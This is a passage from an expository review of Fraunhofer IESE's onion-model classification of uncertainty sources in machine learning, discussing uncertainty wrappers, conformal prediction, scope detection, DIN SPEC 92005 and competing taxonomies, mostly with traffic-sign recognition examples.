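The blood samples also showed a weakness in the guarantee. The calibration set contained almost 2.3 million measurements, but they came from only 33 people, and measurements from one sample aren't independent. In one test sample, the network made a real mistake and the wrapper's range was too narrow to include the true cell count. Jöckel and colleagues say the dependence between measurements is a possible cause. Collecting enough independent measurements would take an unrealistic number of blood samples.

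Neither the study of picture series nor the blood study tested scope compliance. In both, the researchers treated all the data as in scope and built no scope model. For the blood data, they suggest that a scope model could use the patient's age or the usual range of marker intensities.

Conformal prediction is the main alternative with a statistical guarantee. It returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, for example "30 or 80" for a blurred speed limit. In *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) found the wrapper more reliable for estimating the uncertainty of a single answer, which conformal prediction wasn't designed to do. For sets of answers, a combination of the two methods adapted best to the situation. The choice depends on what the rest of the system can use. A car could respond to "30 or 80"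 by driving at 30, but a set is less helpful when the car only needs to know whether there is a stop sign.

### Jumps between neighbouring leaves

Because each situation belongs to exactly one leaf, a small change in one factor can cause a large change in the uncertainty estimate. If the tree splits on whether a pedestrian is more than 15 metres away, the estimate may jump between 14.9 and 15.1 metres, although the picture is almost the same. Each estimate is still correct as an average for its leaf, but a noisy distance reading could push the estimate back and forth across the uncertainty limit at which a car brakes.

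*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* compares the ordinary tree with five smoother methods, using about two million simulated pictures of pedestrians in city traffic. One method, a random forest, averages many trees. The other four use "fuzzy" or "soft" trees, which can send a situation down several branches at once and weight the results. The experiment tested input quality, since its factors included weather, distance and how much of the pedestrian was hidden.

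All five methods smoothed the jumps, but only the random forest improved the Brier score, from .1218 to .1191. The fuzzy methods scored about .137 and the soft ones about .163. The smoother methods also took more effort to interpret and run. The researchers call the choice a trade-off. They consider the forest less attractive in many cases because its overconfidence was .059, compared with less than .000001 for the tree.

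That last comparison is probably misleading. Overconfidence is usually measured by grouping the cases that received the same estimate and comparing that estimate with the group's actual error rate. A tree produces few different estimates, so its groups are large. A smooth method can give almost every case its own estimate, and the error rate of a group of one is either 0% or 100%. A sensible estimate of 30% then looks far too low whenever the output is wrong. The results for the soft trees suggest that this happened, because by the study's measure they separated right from wrong outputs almost perfectly but had the worst Brier scores. The random forest may therefore be a better replacement for the tree than the study suggests, at least where engineers can accept a model that is harder to read.

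### Putting a number on scope

A GPS check can detect that a car has left Germany, but not that German streets have changed. IESE researchers have worked on detecting such changes with SafeML, the method Farhad and colleagues built on, which statistically compares recent inputs with training data. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024) shows that the distance from the training data is much larger for artificially corrupted pictures than for ordinary test pictures. But this distance isn't a probability, and as *Keep your Distance* (2022) points out, the original method didn't specify how large a distance is too large.

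Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) demonstrates Farhad and colleagues' method for turning the distance into an expected error rate. The researchers took half of the German traffic-sign pictures. They added one corruption, such as blur, to the first three quarters of these pictures and another, such as fog, to the last three quarters, so the middle half had both. They then ran a network on 1,500 batches of 50 pictures and fitted a curve relating each batch's distance to its share of errors.

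The first test of the curve used photographs of house numbers as out-of-scope input. Ten batches of house numbers scored between 0.88 and 1.00, while ten batches of traffic signs scored at most 0.112. The second test used a person detector trained on everyday photographs. Similar photographs scored between 0.012 and 0.152, and street scenes from Cityscapes scored between 0.434 and 0.466.

The scores clearly separate the datasets, but that doesn't show that they are accurate error rates. A score of 0.44 on Cityscapes should mean that the detector is wrong about 44% of the time, but Fraunhofer IESE doesn't report how often it was wrong. The curve for traffic signs also comes from blurred and foggy pictures, which are input quality problems in the 2018 classification. It describes how errors increase as pictures get worse, and the same relationship may not hold for unfamiliar signs. The method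 could also be too slow, because the German benchmark has only about 30 pictures of each approach to a sign, so a car could pass a sign before it had collected a batch of 50.

Kläs and colleagues had already explained in 2022 why such a method is hard to validate. Without a representative sample of out-of-scope inputs, researchers can measure how often a detector raises a false alarm but not how often it misses a real problem. They recommend such detectors as a last line of defence and advise against including them in the calculation for an assurance case. For that calculation, they prefer simple checks such as GPS, whose effect engineers can estimate from existing data and expert opinion.

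## How others have used the classification

*DIN SPEC 92005*, a Fraunhofer IESE article about a German specification, lists twelve of the institute's publications on uncertainty from 2018 to 2023, all written or co-written by Kläs. IESE's later papers take the 2018 classification as given. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* credits it with letting engineers separate the three sources mathematically, and Kläs and colleagues use its term "scope compliance" for the chance that a car crosses into France. These citations show that the classification still suits the group that invented it, but they are weak evidence that anyone else needs it.

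Some of IESE's partners have also used the three sources. Farhad was at the University of Mannheim and one co-author was at the University of Hull; the rest of the team worked at IESE. They credit the three sources to the papers on uncertainty wrappers, but call the core one "model performance" instead of "model fit". They had a practical reason to use IESE's categories, since they wanted an estimate of scope compliance that a wrapper could use.

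### Surveys of uncertainty

*A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024), an outside survey, cites Kläs and Vollmer for a broad definition of uncertainty as lack of knowledge and for the argument that an average error is not enough when mistakes have serious consequences. It illustrates that argument with a plot in which the standard error gives a band of the same width around every prediction, while conformal prediction gives each prediction its own interval. In one stretch of the plot, the true values fall outside the constant band, but the conformal intervals are very wide, so a user would know to be careful.

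Fakour and colleagues divide uncertainty into data and model uncertainty instead of adopting Kläs and Vollmer's three sources. Data uncertainty covers missing values, scarce examples, noise, false labels and scope, while model uncertainty covers the choice of model type, training decisions and parameters. They put scope under data because it depends on which dataset the developers choose to represent the application. They acknowledge that other researchers treat a change in the distribution of inputs as a separate source, which is closer to Kläs and Vollmer's view.

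A table in the same survey, adapted from a 2023 survey by Gawlikowski and colleagues, comes much closer to the onion model. It describes three inputs to a model that tells cats from dogs. An ordinary picture of a dog should get a low uncertainty if the model classifies it correctly. A blurred picture of a dog should get a higher one even if the model is right. Given a picture of a bird, the model should decline to answer. These cases correspond fairly well to model fit, data quality and scope compliance, but the table compares each input with the training data. By that comparison, a blurred picture of a dog would be an ordinary input if the model had been trained on plenty of similar pictures. For Kläs and Vollmer, it would still be a quality problem as long as the cleaned test pictures were sharp.

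The survey shows that outside researchers can accept the 2018 paper's argument about averages and still prefer another list of sources, but one survey is too little evidence to tell how most of them use the paper.

*Surveying Uncertainty Representation* (Mäkelburg, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2025) covers cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes, as in cars and power grids. Its review of uncertainty sources includes a scheme with 26 sources, but not Kläs and Vollmer's classification, which has three. It does include a related ontology, a formal vocabulary for describing uncertainty, by Bandyszak and colleagues. Bandyszak also wrote the 2021 chapter on collaborative embedded systems with Jöckel, Kläs and others.

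The survey also suggests that the basic division is older than the 2018 paper. In 2003, Walker and colleagues located uncertainty in a model's context, structure, inputs, parameters and outcomes. Context concerns the boundaries of the modelled system, so it is similar to scope compliance. A taxonomy for self-adaptive software that builds on Walker's work reduces the list to context, model structure and input, which are very close to the layers of the onion. Kläs and Vollmer mainly added the link from each source to a step in a machine-learning project and to something an engineer can measure.

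### A different approach to safety assurance

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) use three dimensions of their own: the input space and task, the data, and the model. They cite nothing by Kläs, although they worked on the same problem at a sister institute, the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) in Munich.

The two sets of three categories look similar but don't match. Burton and Herd use "data" to mean the examples, including their labels, that developers use to train and verify the model. Kläs and Vollmer use "data quality" to describe the image a car is currently processing. Burton and Herd's scheme therefore covers a wrong label in a test set, which the 2018 classification does not. Fog on the road is easier to place in the 2018 classification.

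There is also a disagreement about what engineers can put a number on. Burton and Herd describe a system as acceptably safe if

P(G | A) ≥ AC

Here *A* stands for the assumptions about where and how the system operates, *G* for what its output must achieve, such as locating hazardous objects to within 20 cm, and *AC* for the acceptance criterion. The formula covers only situations where the assumptions hold. Kläs and colleagues add a probability that the car is outside its scope. Burton and Herd treat wrong or outdated assumptions as gaps in the specification, and they think engineers may be able to make only qualitative arguments about such gaps before the system goes into use. Once it is in use, accident rates and other operating figures can provide indirect evidence.

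They support this with the first four levels of economist Sheila Dow's hierarchy of uncertainty. The first two cover randomness and probabilities with confidence intervals. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete, and at the fourth, nobody can assume they know how the system and its surroundings work. By this standard, a wrapper's bound at 99.9% confidence belongs on the second level, but whether the calibration pictures represent German roads belongs on the third. Adding pictures from the same source tightens the bound but doesn't show whether the pictures are representative. IESE had a similar problem with its blood samples.

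Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating the chance that a system is outside its scope from fleet data on where cars have driven, recorded images and how often traffic signs changed in the past. This estimate may rest on little evidence, but it lets engineers compare the risk of leaving the scope with the risk of an ordinary mistake. A purely qualitative argument avoids false precision but doesn't allow that comparison.

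Fraunhofer IKS still uses a different list. Its undated page *Uncertainty Estimation for (High-Risk) AI Systems* locates uncertainties in data, models, scenarios and system behaviour, so the 2018 classification is not used throughout Fraunhofer.

### DIN SPEC 92005

The classification has had more success in German standardisation. DIN SPEC 92005 is a specification on quantifying uncertainty in machine learning from DIN, Germany's national standards body. DIN (2024) lists the March 2024 edition as current. The specification went through the PAS (publicly available specification) procedure, which lets a temporary working group publish a text without the broad consensus that a full German standard needs, so it has less authority than a standard.

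According to Fraunhofer IESE, the DIN specification contains "a practical classification of sources of uncertainty" that draws on Kläs and Vollmer's paper. Clause 4.4 covers the sources of uncertainty in machine-learning models. Its figure is titled "Overview of sources and layers of uncertainty", and the word "layers" fits the onion model.

Clause 7 sets out requirements and recommendations under twelve headings, including "Sources" and "Separation of concerns". In software engineering, separation of concerns means giving different jobs to different components, as an uncertainty wrapper does. The headings "Situation awareness", "Agnosticism" (presumably about the type of model) and "Statistical confidence" also seem to match features of the wrapper. The requirements must be brief, because six of the headings, including "Sources" and "Separation of concerns", are on the same page.

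DIN covers the aleatoric/epistemic distinction only in an informative annex, which provides background and imposes no requirements. Fakour and colleagues, by contrast, introduce the distinction before they discuss sources. DIN's arrangement is consistent with Kläs and Vollmer's view that engineers should start from sources they can measure. Another DIN annex describes two use cases, drone landing and traffic-sign recognition. The second includes a diagram of an uncertainty wrapper and an example decision tree.

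None of this is independent adoption, because Kläs was deputy chairman of the group that wrote the specification. In Fraunhofer IESE's article he recommends the specification while admitting that he is "certainly somewhat biased". The group's other members still had to accept the text, so it is better evidence of acceptance by others than IESE's citations of its own work.

DIN lists DIN SPEC 92005, its specification on uncertainty, among the references of at least one later specification, DIN SPEC 92006. Another of those references is a draft from December 2025, so German standards writers were evidently still using DIN SPEC 92005 then. But the reference to DIN SPEC 92005 is to the whole document, so it doesn't show that anyone used its classification of sources.

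### What longer lists separate

Researchers who start from statistics or measurement science tend to produce longer lists. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, name five sources. Most of the team worked at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national institute for measurement. Metrologists need to account for every contribution to uncertainty because the result of one measurement is often used in the next. The standard guide in metrology explains how to do this for quantities such as length, but a class label such as "stop sign" isn't a quantity, so the team proposes reporting a probability for every possible class.

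That gives more information than the likelihood of an error. Suppose a model reads two signs as 80 km/h, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If the likely alternative is 30 for one sign and 100 for the other, mistaking 30 for 80 would be far more dangerous than mistaking 100 for 80. Prediction uncertainty, as Kläs and Vollmer define it, is the same for both signs.

Gruber and colleagues approach the subject as statisticians, and their review of related work doesn't mention the 2018 paper. They object to the common view that a sufficiently flexible neural network makes uncertainty about the choice of model negligible. That view holds only if developers have measured all the relevant input variables without error, which is often untrue. They also count missing data and changes in how people produce the data as sources of uncertainty.

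The table shows roughly where each scheme places seven causes of error.

| Cause of error | Kläs and Vollmer | Gruber and colleagues | Bilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the training data | No separate class | Label errors | Training data |
| Inaccurate inputs in the training data | No separate class | Measurement error | Training data |
| Missing input variables | Model fit | Omitted variables | Class assignment |
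| Choice of model type | Model fit | Model uncertainty | Choice of model |
| Imperfectly learned parameters | Model fit | Estimation uncertainty | Model parameters |
| Poor input during use | Data quality | Measurement error | New input data |
| Use outside the tested setting | Scope compliance | Changes after deployment | No separate class |

One advantage of the 2018 scheme over Bilson and colleagues' is that it treats use outside the tested setting as a separate source of uncertainty. Bilson and colleagues mention only that the training data must cover the region of interest. This omission is serious for a car that can cross a border and leave the setting it was tested in.

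Missing input variables are the hardest to place. Kläs and Vollmer assign them to model fit. Fakour and colleagues count the choice of inputs as a training decision, and Bilson and colleagues consider the resulting ambiguity inherent in the task. An invented example shows how much can depend on this. Suppose a picture of a speed limit is so small that it could equally well show 30 or 80. Let *Y* be 1 for a limit of 80 and 0 for 30, and let *Z* be the type of road, which the model doesn't know. For this picture, the variance of *Y* splits into two parts:

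Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | Z)] + Var(E[Y | Z])

If the limit is 80 on 5% of such signs in towns and on 95% of those elsewhere, and both types of road are equally common, the total variance is 0.25. Of this, 0.0475 would remain if the road type were known, and the other 0.2025, or 81%, comes from not knowing it. An engineer could blame the low resolution and buy a better camera, or blame the choice of inputs and add a map. Kläs and Vollmer would put the same uncertainty under data quality in the first case and under model fit in the second.

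### Is a shorter list easier to measure?

The practical defence of the 2018 scheme is that engineers can't measure most of the finer distinctions. The case studies by Bilson and colleagues offer some support. In the first, they classified land cover from satellite measurements with a fairly simple statistical model and could model four of their five sources explicitly. In the second, they used a neural network to detect an irregular heartbeat from a wearable device's optical sensor. Their method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and records how much the answers vary. It captures uncertainty from both the data and the model but doesn't model the five sources individually. Traffic-sign recognition also relies on neural networks, so it would probably face the same limit.

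Uncertainty from the choice of model is especially hard to measure. Fakour and colleagues found no work on quantifying model uncertainty that covers the choice between, say, a neural network and a random forest. A car at an intersection doesn't need a separate figure for this, because its developers have already chosen the model and trained the parameters, and it can only respond to the total chance of a mistake. Separating the sources of uncertainty is useful earlier, when developers must decide whether to try another model, correct their labels or collect more data. IESE's own wrapper even combines model fit and input quality into a single figure.

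This defence works for sources that the 2018 scheme merges, because their effects still appear in the measured error rate, but not for wrong labels in the test data, which distort that rate. A longer list doesn't necessarily solve this problem, since Bilson and colleagues discuss label errors only in training data. Whichever list they use, engineers have to check a sample of the test labels and allow for the mistakes they find, much as Kläs and colleagues did in their stop-sign example.
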